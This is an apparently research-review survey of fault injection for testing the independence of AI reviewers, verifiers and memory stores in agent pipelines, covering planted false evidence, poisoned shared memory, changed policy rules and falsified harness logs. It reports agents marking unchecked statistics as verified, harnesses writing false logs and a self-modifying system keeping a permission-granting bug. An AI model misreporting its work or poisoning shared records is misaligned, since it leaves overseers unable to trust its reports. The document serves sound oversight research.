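A map contains only the dependencies that people or programs recorded. Even in data centres, where most components are physical, Zhai's prototype needed users to list the relevant software by hand, and Zhai found no systematic way to collect power dependencies with widely available tools. That gap is serious because a storm in Dublin once cut power to both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the region. A customer who rented from both for redundancy could not have learned from either company's public information that they shared a power source.

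For agents, some of the recording can be automatic. *GRADE* (2026) builds a dependency graph from a run's own trace, and a more detailed version adds logs of the files, databases and tools that the agent read or wrote. These logs may contain sensitive data from the task, so they need their own access controls. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) traces each argument of a tool call back to the user's prompt or to the earlier calls that supplied it. But its graph contains only the prompt and the tool calls, so two tools that read the same database would appear as separate sources, which is the mistake in He and Yu's example of the two interfaces.

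A trace also omits anything the run did not use. In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) describe this problem at Netflix, where traces recorded which services answered a request but not the caches and backups that could have answered instead. They had to identify these alternatives and add them to the model separately. In an agent pipeline, a trace may likewise contain the monitoring figure a reviewer used but not the database status the reviewer would have looked up if the figure had been missing.

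When the record has gaps, He and Yu treat every unknown dependency as shared, which lowers κ_E and so errs on the side of caution. *Agent-Sentry* applies a similar rule to security, treating any source it cannot identify as hostile. Both rules work when the record has a visible blank, such as evidence with no stated origin, but they are less useful when the record looks complete. If each interface has a name and an owner, nothing prompts anyone to ask whether the interfaces share a database. A team that must reach a minimum κ_E also has little incentive to ask, since finding another shared dependency can only lower its score.

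A path on the map does not always mean a failure, because an exposed reviewer may still judge correctly. He and Yu therefore distinguish exposure, which needs only a path, from criticality. A fault is critical for a reviewer if changing it, with other conditions held fixed, can change whether the reviewer's verdict is right. They note that provenance records cannot establish criticality, because they show only what happened, not what would have happened if the fault had been different.

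### Using planted faults and the map together

A planted fault supplies the missing comparison only if the false value would change the decision. If the query count were changed from three to two, a correct rule check would still reject the deletion, so the tester should change it to zero.

The map predicts which checks a planted fault can affect. Suppose it shows paths from the monitoring feed to the reviewer model and the rule check, but none to the log comparison. If the log comparison also switches to approval whenever the feed is false, the map is missing a path, and the tester should look for something like a summary computed from the feed. If the reviewer model still rejects the deletion, it may have used another source, detected an inconsistency in the figures, or never read the false value. In all of these cases, the tester should keep the path on the map unless they can show that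 it does not exist, because extra paths do not invalidate the bound on unsafe approvals, but a missing path can.

A planted fault can reveal only the dependencies downstream of it. In the example of the two interfaces, a false value in the first interface's reply reaches only the first reviewer. The second reviewer would object, so the two would look independent even though their interfaces share a database. A false value in the data that the first interface reads from that database would mislead both reviewers. Testers should plant the fault as far upstream as they safely can, while leaving an anchor record unaffected so that the right answer stays available.

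The map also narrows down which faults to plant. The tester lists the minimal sets of faults that cover a decisive coalition and starts with sets of one, since a single fault is easier to plant and usually more likely to occur naturally. Where incident records give rough fault rates, the tester can rank the sets by probability, as Zhai does. If every minimal set has at least two faults, the tester can plant the faults in a set together, such as a false feed and a false log, and also plant each alone for comparison.

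Planting single faults is useful even when κ_E is 2 or more, because it tests the assumptions behind that value. If one planted fault repeatedly gets an unsafe action approved, the map is missing a path, the reviewers share a weakness that the basis does not list, or the policy permits the action. A single approval is weaker evidence, because another reviewer may have made an unrelated mistake in that run.

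The tester then uses each result to update the map, as in lineage-driven fault injection. In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Alvaro and Tymon describe each experiment as either exposing a bug or revealing another way to reach the correct result, which improves the model for the next experiment. If the reviewer rejects the deletion despite the false feed, the tester can look in the reviewer's tool-call log for the evidence it used, add that source to the map, and include it in the next planted combination. This loop succeeded at Netflix on ordinary services, but it is still a proposal for checks built on language models. He and Yu have tested their own model only in simulation, with a 120-task benchmark specified for later use.

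Alvaro and Tymon acknowledge that their original method relies on a system that once succeeded under given faults succeeding under them every time. This assumption does not hold for language models, which can give different verdicts on identical input, so a single correct rejection is weak evidence of what the next run will produce. If a reviewer rejects the deletion in all 100 runs with the true count but in only 70 of 100 with the false one, it depends on the feed, even though most of its verdicts were still right.

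## Planting a false entry in shared evidence or memory

Evidence is a good place to start planting faults because a tester can change one value without changing the case, the rules or the checks. Czerwinski proposes a test for agent memory but reports no results, and He and Yu compare quorums in a simulation. Several groups measured related effects on real models in the second half of 2026.

### A contradiction in one index

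An agent with long-term memory usually looks up facts through an index, which returns the stored entries closest in meaning to a query. Suppose a pipeline looks up the same fact through two such paths and goes ahead only if the answers match. The comparison is worth little if both paths end in the same store. Czerwinski proposes finding out by planting a contradiction in one of them. For the replica, the steps would be:

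1. In a sandbox, the tester picks a fact that both paths can retrieve, such as a note that the finance team uses the replica for its monthly report.
2. The tester runs the query through both paths and records each answer with its provenance ID, which identifies the stored entry behind it. This run is the negative control, and both answers should be true.
3. The tester writes a contradictory note, that nobody uses the replica, into path A's index only.
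4. The tester runs the same query through both paths again.
5. The tester compares the two answers and their provenance IDs, and notes whether the pipeline's own comparison raised an alarm.

Czerwinski describes the results in the first two rows of this table. The other rows follow from the same reasoning.

| Path A | Path B | Provenance IDs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Different | The paths are separate for this fault, and the comparison should raise an alarm |
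| False | False | Same | The paths are coupled, because both read one entry |
| False | False | Different | The paths are coupled through something that copies entries between them |
| True | True | Same as before the fault | The fault had no effect, so the run is no evidence either way |
| True | False | Different | The tester has confused the two paths, or the map is wrong |

Czerwinski counts a result as coupling only if both paths return the false value and the provenance IDs match. The ID requirement seems too strict. If a nightly job copied new entries from A's index to B's under fresh IDs, both paths would return the false value, but the IDs wouldn't match. Path B returned the true value in the control run, so the false value must have come from the planted entry. A tester can therefore establish coupling without matching IDs, although they help explain it.

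If both paths return the false value, they share entries. This result doesn't show whether they share an embedding model, the program that turns text into the numbers an index uses for ranking, which is Czerwinski's example of a shared upstream for this test. Path B cannot return an entry that its index does not hold, however similarly the two paths rank entries. To test the embedding model, the tester would have to put the false entry in both indexes next to the true one and see whether both paths rank the false entry first. Repeating the run with a different embedding model on one path would then show whether the shared model was responsible.

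When both answers stay true, the false note may rank below the true one, a filter may have refused to store it, or the model may have worked out the right answer from something else in its context. In *Your Agent's Memory Looks Like It Works*, Hendricks reports that he built a memory store for Claude Code and believed for about six months that it was supplying the agent's answers, when they were coming from the product's built-in memory. He later tested his own store by planting a value in it, but the store's filter rejected the value because it looked like a leaked password. He then turned to a random six-word phrase, which the model could not have guessed, and got it back with the entry's ID. The built-in memory was off during this run, and he has not yet tested which store takes precedence when both are on.

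*MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which proposes a defence against false memories in multi-agent systems, measures these stages separately. It measures the share of attempted false entries that the system stores, the share that stay active after a dormant period, and the share of retrieved false entries that pass a filter and enter an agent's prompt. If a false entry is stored but never enters a prompt, the checks are not exposed to it.

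Ordinary logs can help a tester choose which store to test. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents used a store that nobody had told them was shared. Once a listing showed an agent an entry written by another, the agent read it in 98% of runs. A tester can count such reads with little effort, leaving out cases where an agent reads its own entries. The count shows only that information can flow between two agents, not that a verdict depends on it.

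### One false package out of three

He and Yu specify a benchmark in which the fault is in the evidence that reviewers receive. Each of its 120 tasks is a proposed change to a company's systems, such as deleting infrastructure, loosening a security rule or granting someone emergency access. Eighty of the changes are unsafe and 40 are safe. Every task comes with the true state of the system, a short formula that determines from that state whether the change is safe, and three packages of evidence. On unsafe tasks, the first package is false and the other two are true.

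Each true package contains enough information to reach the right verdict without the others. If a package left out the deciding fact, its reviewer might approve an unsafe change for that reason alone. A comparison of shared and separate evidence would then partly measure how much the reviewers knew, rather than the effect of a common source.

In one of these tasks, the replica deletion, the false package is a figure of zero queries from the monitoring service CloudWatch. The true packages are the network traffic record and the database engine's own status, either of which shows that the replica is in use.

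Three reviewers vote, and in the main version two approvals are enough to pass the proposal. Each reviewer sees only the proposal, a standard prompt and one evidence package, so reviewers cannot influence each other. If all three receive the CloudWatch package, even a reviewer that reasons perfectly from its evidence will approve the deletion. If each receives a different package, one sees zero queries and two see activity. If those two act on what they see, the deletion fails by two votes to one. In He and Yu's terms, separating the evidence raises the structural cut from 1 to 2.

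The benchmark combines this choice of evidence with a choice of models, which gives four quorums. The last column shows how often each quorum approved an unsafe change in He and Yu's simulation.

| Quorum | Models | Evidence | Unsafe approvals (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Same | Shared | 97.3% |
| Q2 | Different | Shared | 96.8% |
| Q3 | Same | Separate | 6.7% |
| Q4 | Different | Separate | 6.7% |

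These figures come from simulated reviewers, which He and Yu programmed to approve with set probabilities that depended on whether a fault reached them. They left the run on real language models for later.

The results are close to what one can work out by hand from the assumptions. When false monitoring data reaches a programmed reviewer, it approves the unsafe change 94% of the time. He and Yu's other expected values imply that a reviewer with true evidence approves about 4% of the time. If the false data reaches all three reviewers, at least two approve with probability

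3 × 0.94² × 0.06 + 0.94³ = 99.0%.

If it reaches only one, an unsafe approval nearly always requires that reviewer to approve and at least one of the others to make its own mistake:

0.94 × (1 − 0.96²) = 7.4%.

The published rates are slightly lower because they average over four kinds of evidence fault, and the other three mislead a reviewer less often. The large gap between shared and separate evidence therefore follows from the probabilities that He and Yu chose. The finding that using different models makes no difference also follows from those choices, since the comparison includes no model faults.

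The simulation confirms that the code behaves as the theory requires, and it produces testable predictions. The programmed reviewers disagreed in about 26% of faulty cases with shared evidence and about 91% with separate evidence. If real reviewers behaved similarly, a single false source would usually cause a split vote with separate evidence. Requiring all three approvals would reduce unsafe approvals to about 0.1% with separate evidence but only to 73–74% with shared evidence.

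At least one later account presents the simulation as an experiment. *Epistemic Fault Domains and What They Mean for Codex CLI Multi-Agent Safety*, a practitioner article on Daniel Vaughan's website, reports that He and Yu ran their 120 tasks across the four quorums. It also gives Q4 a rate of 0.1% with two approvals required, but that figure is for the version that requires all three. A reader would conclude that using different models greatly strengthens separate evidence, but in the simulation it added no benefit.

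### The same comparison with real models

In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with real language models and their own tasks. Two models proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing a database's structure. Two verifier calls then checked each proposal, and both had to approve. The first call always went to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which read the proposing model's data through a second interface. The second call went to either Qwen3-4B or Phi-4-mini, another small model, and used either the same source or a separately maintained copy.

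| Second verifier call | Unsafe approvals, all conditions | Unsafe approvals, shared source stale |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% | 91.5% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% | 81.7% |
| Same model, separate source | 33.3% | 9.8% |
| Different model, separate source | 22.9% | 7.3% |

The first column of results covers 849 unsafe proposals, and the second covers 164 of those. Changing the source while keeping the model reduced unsafe approvals by 40.9 percentage points overall, and changing the model while keeping the source reduced them by 11.3. As in the simulation, the evidence mattered more than the model. The results also suggest that a second model can help, but part of that benefit probably comes from Phi-4-mini being stricter. When reading the shared source, Phi-4-mini rejected 31% of safe proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen3-4B.

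The separate source was itself out of date in about one scenario in ten, which could explain most of the 9.8% rate of unsafe approvals that remained when the shared source was stale. In another condition, where every source was stale, switching the same model to the separate source lowered the rate only from 87.4% to 80.5%.

The effect disappeared in a test on questions about financial tables. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of unsafe answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read a correct one from a separate source. Better evidence cannot help a verifier that cannot interpret it. A verifier that rejects every answer, as Phi-4-mini did here, would also pass any planted-fault test that used only bad proposals, whatever evidence it read.

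Zheng and colleagues also gave the better evidence to the model that proposed the action and let it reconsider 192 unsafe proposals once. After it saw the separate source, 69.8% of its proposals were still unsafe, compared with 92.2% after it saw the stale source again. Seeing accurate evidence often didn't change the model's decision, so a tester has to check the verdict as well as the evidence that reached the model.

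In a smaller trial on a working database service, votes that relied on a stale shared cache let through four unsafe actions, while votes that included a separate read let through none. The separate read didn't help when another program changed the data between the checks and the action. In 36 such runs, every arrangement that relied only on verifiers let through the same 12 unsafe actions, because all the evidence was true when the verifiers read it.

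### When several sources repeat one falsehood

Both designs pair one false source with one or two true ones, at least when the evidence is separate. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) varied the number of false sources. Four detection tools labelled records of network traffic as harmless or as a type of attack, and a language model combined their labels into a verdict or abstained. Zhang replaced the output of one, two or three tools with the same wrong label.

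With one false tool out of four, accuracy fell from 100% to between 64% and 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 97% to between 50% and 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models mostly abstained, which counted as an error, and almost never adopted the false label. With three false tools, both models had an accuracy of 8% or less, and they adopted the false label in 39% to 52% of cases. A tester who records only approvals and rejections would miss the abstentions. An abstaining check stops the error for now, but it passes the decision to a person who may trust the same tools.

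Zhang then gave the models an anchor record, the result of an independent check that compared the raw traffic with labelled examples and never used the tools' output. With three false tools, the models were now right in 84% to 88% of cases. The check alone was right in every case, so the models lost accuracy by weighing it against the tools. When Zhang also introduced errors into the labelled examples, those errors carried over into the verdicts. Giving the models the anchor record still worked best when two or more tools were false, but with at most one false tool it was better to count the check as a fifth vote. A team that relies on an anchor record therefore also needs to know how often the record is wrong.

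### One altered image and two channels

Sometimes two checks have to use the same evidence. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, studied an agent that judges from a photograph whether a skin lesion is cancerous. Its tool channel finds the five most similar photographs in a labelled collection and takes the majority label. Its reasoning channel, a vision-language model that can process both images and text, examines the photograph, calls tools and gives the final diagnosis. A simple alarm goes off if the two channels give different labels.

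The planted fault was text added to the photograph that suggested the wrong diagnosis. It reached both channels. The tool channel could process the photograph in two orders. In the crop-first order, the channel cut out the lesion before searching for similar images, so text on the lesion stayed large enough for the retrieval model to read. In the full-image order, it shrank the whole photograph first, and the text became too small to read reliably. The models, photographs and added text were the same in both orders.

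The text might have misled the tool simply by covering part of the lesion. To rule this out, Paul and colleagues added a neutral overlay with the same size, position, contrast and number of characters but no diagnostic content. They then measured how far each alteration moved the retrieval model's internal representation of the image towards the meaning of the misleading text, compared with unrelated phrases. The misleading text scored 0.37, while the neutral overlay scored 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Blurring and compressing the images moved the representation almost as far in total as the misleading text did, but not towards the false diagnosis.

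Every case falls into one of five cells:

| Cell | Tool channel | Reasoning channel | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Right | Right | No |
| C2 | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| C3 | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| C4a | Wrong | Wrong, same label | No |
| C4b | Wrong | Wrong, different label | Yes |

With only two labels, cancer and non-cancer, two wrong answers always match, so C4b is empty. The alarm's recall, the share of cases with at least one error in which it goes off, is

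recall = (p₂ + p₃) / (p₂ + p₃ + p₄ₐ),

where each p is the probability of the cell with that number. This is an exact limit for any alarm that only compares the two labels. Making the alarm more sensitive cannot raise it, since in C4a there is no difference to detect.

The main test used 344 photographs from 206 patients in a Brazilian collection and two reasoning models with about 7 billion parameters each. The results below are averages over the two models.

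| | Crop-first | Full-image |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels wrong, share of all cases | 55% | 35% |
| Both channels wrong, share of cases with an error | 71% | 43% |
| Recall of the disagreement alarm | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Both channels wrong at a second hospital | 49% | 31% |

Based on the first two rows, roughly 77% of crop-first cases and 81% of full-image cases contained at least one error. The crop-first order did not produce more faulty cases, but more of its faulty cases were joint errors that the alarm could not detect. In the full-image order, the most common outcome was C3 (38% of all cases). The tool could not read the misleading text and still answered correctly, so its answer revealed the reasoning model's mistake.

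Ordinary testing would have given a team no reason to expect this. On unaltered photographs, the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on cancer and non-cancer images) was 77.2% for crop-first and 76.6% for full-image. Neither order is always better. When the misleading text was at the edge of the photograph, both channels were wrong in at most 9% of cases in either order, because cropping removed the text and shrinking made it unreadable.

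The second hospital, in Argentina, supplied 309 photographs from 225 patients. The orders differed by 18 percentage points there (95% interval 9 to 27), compared with 20 points in the main test. The retrieval tool still searched the Brazilian collection, so the result covers new patients and photographs but not a separately built system.

The channels share the photograph, and the reasoning model also receives the similar cases that the tool has found. When Paul and colleagues withheld these cases from the reasoning model, joint errors fell from 55% to 38% in the crop-first order and from 35% to 28% in the full-image order. So some of the coupling came from the tool's mistakes. The remaining joint errors are consistent with the text misleading each channel directly. Some would probably have happened anyway, since the reasoning model also got nearly a quarter of the unaltered photographs wrong.

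A separate text detector flagged 87% of the joint errors in the crop-first order. It helped because it looked for added text instead of interpreting the lesion, so it would miss other kinds of fault. Paul and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, comparing specific diagnoses instead of two broad labels, which would make some joint errors show up as disagreement. The experiment covers one medical task, and only 58% of the diagnoses in the Brazilian collection were confirmed by biopsy.

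He and Yu's simulation and Paul and colleagues' experiment share a basic design. Both take cases with known answers, plant one upstream fault, keep the reviewers the same, and change only how the fault can reach them. Both count joint errors rather than agreement. The main difference is that He and Yu chose the probability that a fault changes a reviewer's verdict, while Paul and colleagues measured it. Choosing it let He and Yu try many quorum sizes and voting rules with almost no effort. The measurement covers only the models and kind of fault that Paul and colleagues tested.

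If the agent acted only when both channels agreed, a fault in the photograph would reach both channels in either order, so the structural cut would be 1 for both orders. Yet in the experiment, one order had 20 percentage points more joint errors than the other. A map of dependencies shows that the fault can reach both channels, but in this case the damage depended on whether the fault was still legible when it arrived, which the map doesn't show.

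### False entries in memory shared by several agents

A false entry in shared memory differs from a false document because agents can copy it, reword it and write it back. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when they do. Six agents worked for six rounds with a shared store that logged every read and write. Some received false information from their sources. At the end, another instance of the same model answered a question using only the store. All the content was fictional, so the model could not correct an entry from its own knowledge.

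The researchers ran this test with three open models and with Claude Opus 5. When the store contained one false entry and no true entry that contradicted it, the answering model gave the false value in 97% to 99% of cases. When the agents had written nothing to the store, it always declined to answer. The answering model therefore relied almost entirely on the store, even when it was Claude Opus 5, the stronger model.

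A competing true entry gave substantial protection against a false one. In 160 cases with one of each, 15% of answers gave only the false value and another 29% gave both. The models also differed more from each other, with Qwen3.5-9B mentioning the false value in 60% of these cases and Claude Opus 5 in 16%. In all of these cases, an authoritative source later confirmed the truth, so the protection may be weaker elsewhere. It was also weaker when three or more false entries appeared next to one true entry, with 42% of answers giving only the false value.

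This affects Czerwinski's memory test, where the original fact normally stays in path A's index next to the planted contradiction. Path A may then return the true value in many runs despite the false entry, and a tester who runs the query once could wrongly conclude that the fault had no effect. Replacing the original entry would make the fault stronger, but the test would then show how the checks respond to a wrong memory rather than to a conflict between two memories.

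Li and colleagues also tested checks that decide whether a claim may enter the shared store. One check, taken from the published defence A-MemGuard, tests whether a claim is consistent with its cited sources and with existing entries. It rejected 18% of false claims from Llama-3.1-8B and at most 1% from each of the other three models. With Claude Opus 5, it held back about a third of the true claims and rejected none of the false ones. The false claims agreed with the false sources they cited, so checking them against those sources could not expose them.

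Another check required support from two separate sources and treated near-identical texts as one. It always rejected a claim whose second source was a word-for-word copy of the first, but it accepted the false claim in 72% of runs when the copy was reworded. The researchers then gave the check a perfect record of which source had copied which, something no real pipeline would have. With this record, it also rejected the reworded copies, but it accepted a false claim in 95% of runs when two sources with no copying link both supported it. Knowing where claims come from can keep a team from counting one source twice, but it can't reveal that two separate sources are both wrong.

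The team also switched off the agents' access to the shared store but kept the answering model's. With Claude Opus 5, the number of claims per run fell from 8.3 to 2.2, but the total number of false entries hardly changed, from 28 to 27. Most of the agents' claims had resulted from reading the store. In this setting, shared memory mainly added repetition, which a check that counts supporting statements could easily treat as corroboration.

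The source of a claim may also affect how much agents trust it. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) found that a false claim misled debating agents more often when it came from shared memory than when one agent stated it. A tester who plants a fault in a reviewer's conversation may therefore underestimate the harm the same fault would do in shared memory.

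Repetition also makes a planted memory harder to remove. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies agents that have private memories and can publish articles on a simulated web. It describes a loop in which honest agents accept a false claim, remember it and publish it again, so the claim can survive after the agents that invented it withdraw. Deleting the planted entry may therefore leave copies in other agents' memories, where they could distort the next test. It is safer to restore the whole sandbox, including every agent's private memory, from a snapshot taken before the fault was planted.

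## Changing a rule or falsifying a record

A check with accurate evidence can still approve the wrong action if it applies a wrong rule, or if it compares a claim with a log that the agent wrote. Czerwinski proposes a test for each problem but reports no results. No published experiment appears to run the rule test as he describes it, although two measure closely related failures. There is more evidence on falsified records, because one research team has altered agents' logs and counted how many changes various checks detected.

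### Changing a refund limit

Suppose a customer-service agent may refund up to $100 on its own authority, and a second agent, the checker, reviews each decision. The company also keeps a policy register that neither agent can edit, which lists version 7 of the refund rule as the current one. Czerwinski advises the tester to state beforehand what the checker should detect. In this case, it should detect any decision that relies on a version other than the registered one. The test then runs as follows:

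1. In a sandbox, the tester submits a request for $500. The agent should refuse it, and the checker should agree.
2. The tester changes the limit to $1,000 in the sandbox copy of the rule file and labels it version 8. The register still lists version 7.
3. The tester submits the same request again. The agent should now approve the refund, and the checker should object.

The request has to fall between the two limits, because a request for $50 or $5,000 would get the same verdict under either rule.

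If the checker raises no objection, Czerwinski concludes that both agents were using the same cached policy, but the silence could have other causes. The agents may be coupled, meaning that both loaded the edited file, so the checker applied the $1,000 limit and found nothing wrong. Or both may have used a copy cached before the edit, in which case the agent refused the refund as before and the checker was right to agree. The fault then never reached the agent, so the run doesn't test how the checker would treat a wrong approval. Finally, the checker may not have consulted any rule, and may have passed the decision because the agent's explanation sounded reasonable. Giving this checker its own copy of the rule file would not help unless something also made it read the file.

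The log can separate these cases if it contains the right entries:

| What happened | Version in the register | Version the agent applied | Version the checker applied | Agent's verdict before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both loaded the edited rule | 7 | 8 | 8 | Refuse, then approve |
| Both used an old cached copy | 7 | 7 | 7 | Refuse, then refuse |
| The checker consulted no rule | 7 | 8 | None | Refuse, then approve |

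The agent's verdicts are enough to identify the cached copy. Telling the other two cases apart requires the checker's entry. The program that loads the rule should write this entry, because a language model can cite a rule it never opened. A fingerprint computed from the rule's text is safer than a version number, because someone can change the limit and forget to update the version.

If the log has no such entry, the tester can remove the rule from the checker's input and see whether the checker's verdicts change. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which pairs an acting agent with a separate policy verifier, includes a similar variant in which the verifier gets a checklist but not the policy.

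Czerwinski's summary table attributes a missed fault to a checker that still reads the rule from before the change. But in the refund example, that checker would catch the fault, because it would apply the old $100 limit and object to the refund. Once its cache refreshed, it would load the edited rule and approve the same refund, so the tester should repeat the run after the caches expire.

An objection doesn't prove that the checker consulted the rule either. In *PROBE* (2026), a language model judging policy compliance flagged 77% of 207 instances as violations, while human annotators flagged 20%. The model missed only four real violations. The tester should also submit a legitimate $50 refund to expose a checker that objects too readily.

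The result also applies only to the clause that the tester changed. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into programs that check an agent's tool calls. A judge that read the full policy flagged 14 actions that the program had passed, under clauses missing from the program, such as one on recalculating a price. Similarly, a checker may have a rule for the refund limit but none for the refund deadline.

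### What agents do with an outdated policy

In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a policy changes and agents keep using the old one. They prohibited some actions that had been permitted and permitted some that had been prohibited. Each row below covers 240 runs, and the current policy permitted the action in half of them.

| How the system handled the change | Actions that broke the current policy | Permitted actions completed |
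|---|---|---|
| Used the cached policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Reread the current policy | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Reread it, then applied a version check | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

With the cached policy, the system carried out every newly prohibited action and none of the newly permitted ones. The version check stopped the one wrong action that remained after rereading the policy, but it also blocked 37 permitted actions. In a separate comparison, the version check rejected every proposal based on the old policy. Agents had one chance to correct each proposal, and none of the corrections succeeded.

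The policy change was real, and the final check had access to the current policy, so the experiment did not test whether two checks share a rule. But it does show that caching can completely hide a change from an agent. When a rule test produces no alarm, there is therefore a serious possibility that the checks were reading a cached copy.

A version check can miss a policy change if it compares two saved values. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an AI system that repeatedly tried to improve its own code. One program written during this process stored permission decisions to save time. Before reusing a decision, it compared the policy version saved with that decision against another saved value. The two could match even after the policy had changed, so the program kept granting permissions that the new policy had withdrawn. The selection process kept this program until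 iteration 40 because it had a higher stored score than a repaired program that existed at iteration 9.

### A wrong model name in the log

Many pipelines send different kinds of request to different models and log which model answered. Suppose refund decisions should go to a large model and simple greetings to a small one. Czerwinski's anchor record for this case is a manifest that lists which model should handle each kind of request and is fixed when the company builds the software. The tester lets the large model decide a refund but writes the small model's name into the log. A check that compares the log with the manifest should flag the mismatch. If it doesn't, it probably compared the log with itself or a copy.

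The false name should be one that the manifest assigns to another kind of request, because a simple format check could catch an invented name without using the manifest. The tester also has to confirm that the false entry is still in the log when the check runs.

The manifest records only which model *should* have answered, a limitation that Czerwinski's test does not expose. If a routing fault sends refund decisions to the small model while the log still names the large one, the log matches the manifest and the check passes. A tester can plant this fault too, by switching the model while keeping the log entry consistent with the manifest. Catching it requires a record of which model actually answered, such as the model provider's own record of the call.

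A name can still be correct after the thing it refers to has changed. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to external tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to respond differently, although every server still reported its original version. A check that compared version numbers with an anchor would have missed all seven changes.

### Measured tests of falsified logs

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested records on a larger scale. They studied coding agents, which run inside a harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls and writes the log. In 28 runs they made a harness falsify its own log as it worked, by leaving out one of the model's replies or adding a sentence the model never produced. The harness also sealed its log with a hash chain, a series of linked fingerprints that reveals later edits. All 28 false logs passed the hash-chain check,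 because nobody had edited them after the harness wrote them. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) includes 500 trials of tampering with log entries. Trials like these are a useful test of the seal, but they don't cover entries that were false when they were written.

Dai and colleagues then tested readers and an outside ledger, which is a second log kept by programs that the harness does not control. The ledger records the harness's traffic with the model and the processes that the harness starts. A mechanical comparison checks for anything that appears in one log but not the other.

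| Check | Altered logs reported | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading the log | 49% of 115 | 5% of 115 |
| Majority of three human readers | 37% of 115 | 10% of 115 |
| Comparison with the outside ledger | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The ledger results come from a different set of runs, for which the researchers had fixed the comparison rules in advance. Even so, the gap is large. On a further 115 altered logs in five formats, the ledger comparison flagged 109. As a positive control, the researchers also compared 199 unaltered logs with ledgers from the wrong runs. The comparison flagged every one, which shows that the lack of false alarms did not come from rules too loose to detect a mismatch.

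The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, sometimes rejected a model's reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving logs that looked complete.

An outside log can still be wrong if it receives only falsified data. In another 14 runs, the researchers changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the harness's log. The ledger's copy of the model traffic therefore contained the same false results. But the ledger's process record also included each test's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The exit codes revealed the falsification in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and they raised no alarms in 14 control runs. The experiments covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so they do not show how well the method works for long-running agents.

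### Who may write the anchor

Keeping the anchor in a separate file is not enough to make it independent. If the agent's account can edit both the log and the manifest, an agent that notices a mismatch may edit the manifest to match the log. Taking away its write access to the manifest prevents this, but a release script might still fill in the manifest and the router's settings from the same variable, so one typing error would put the same wrong model in both. A tester therefore needs to find out who can write to the anchor and where its contents come from.

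Under Czerwinski's proposal, the operator chooses the anchor and the expected result at the time of the original decision. A scheduled program then compares the two and can raise an alarm, but it is not authorized to change the decision's status. The anchor must be out of reach of the session that wrote the decision. Examples include a vendor's receipt and a test result signed by an outside service. Czerwinski also rules out records that the operator could rewrite.

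That last requirement seems stricter than most teams need. If the aim is to catch an agent's mistakes, the anchor only has to be beyond the agent's reach. Dai and colleagues did this by giving the ledger's writers their own database accounts and confining each run to a network whose only exit was the logging program. A company that has to convince an outside auditor needs more, because its staff could rewrite the ledger. For this case, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly.

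### The Failure-First count

Failure-First, an AI safety research project, describes a failure of this kind in its own records. Several agents maintained a file of project statistics, which gave 17,311 as the verified number of results that a language model had graded. The project's operator queried the database and found 10,944. The file also listed 220 ungraded results, while the database held 6,342.

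According to the project's reconstruction, agents had copied the figure from session to session and updated the "last verified" date without querying the database. At least once, an agent confirmed the figure by comparing the statistics file with a second file. Agents had filled in the second file from the first, so the match was not evidence that either was right.

The two wrong counts add up to 17,531 and the two correct ones to 17,286, a difference of 1.4%. A rough check of the total could easily have passed, even though the file's count of graded results was 58% too high.

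Failure-First documented this single case itself, and nobody planted the error. The project could not identify the session that introduced it. It argues that systems with shared status files are prone to such errors because these systems reward agents for finishing quickly, but one case cannot establish that. The case does show that two separate files can fail as a check when one is the source of the other.

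Failure-First proposes requiring any agent that marks a figure as verified to query the database and store a fingerprint of the result. Verified status would also expire after a set time. A tester could test such a safeguard by writing a wrong count into the statistics file and asking an agent to verify it. The safeguard works if the agent restores the database's figure and fails if the agent changes only the date.

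*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) reports a small measured example of this problem. An agent worked in a repository that lists how many skills (reusable instruction files) it contains. In all three runs without an automatic check, the agent left an outdated count. When the check was active, it rejected the outdated count before the agent could save the change, and the agent then corrected the number.

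### Counting sources instead of agents

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposed a panel of different models to vote on changes to a company's systems. Each model could read some of the system's state, but all of them also judged the same file of evidence, which the agent proposing the change had compiled. In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026), agents may still propose actions and arguments, but an ordinary program decides, and it gives no weight to how many agents agree.

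Suppose a database's main server stops answering. Promoting a replica is right if the server has crashed, but if it is still running and a network fault has cut it off, promotion could leave two main servers accepting conflicting changes. The program can use a direct query, a separate management connection and a service that records which server is in charge. An agent has to submit proofs, each using signed readings and approved rules to show that the action is justified.

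The program finds the largest set of proofs in which no two share a source, and counts the proofs in that set. Suppose three readings come from separate sources, and three proofs use readings 1 and 2, readings 2 and 3, and readings 1 and 3. Any two of these proofs share a reading, so the count is 1. This count is cautious, because two readings would have to be false to undermine all three proofs. Five agents that cite the same reading also count as 1.

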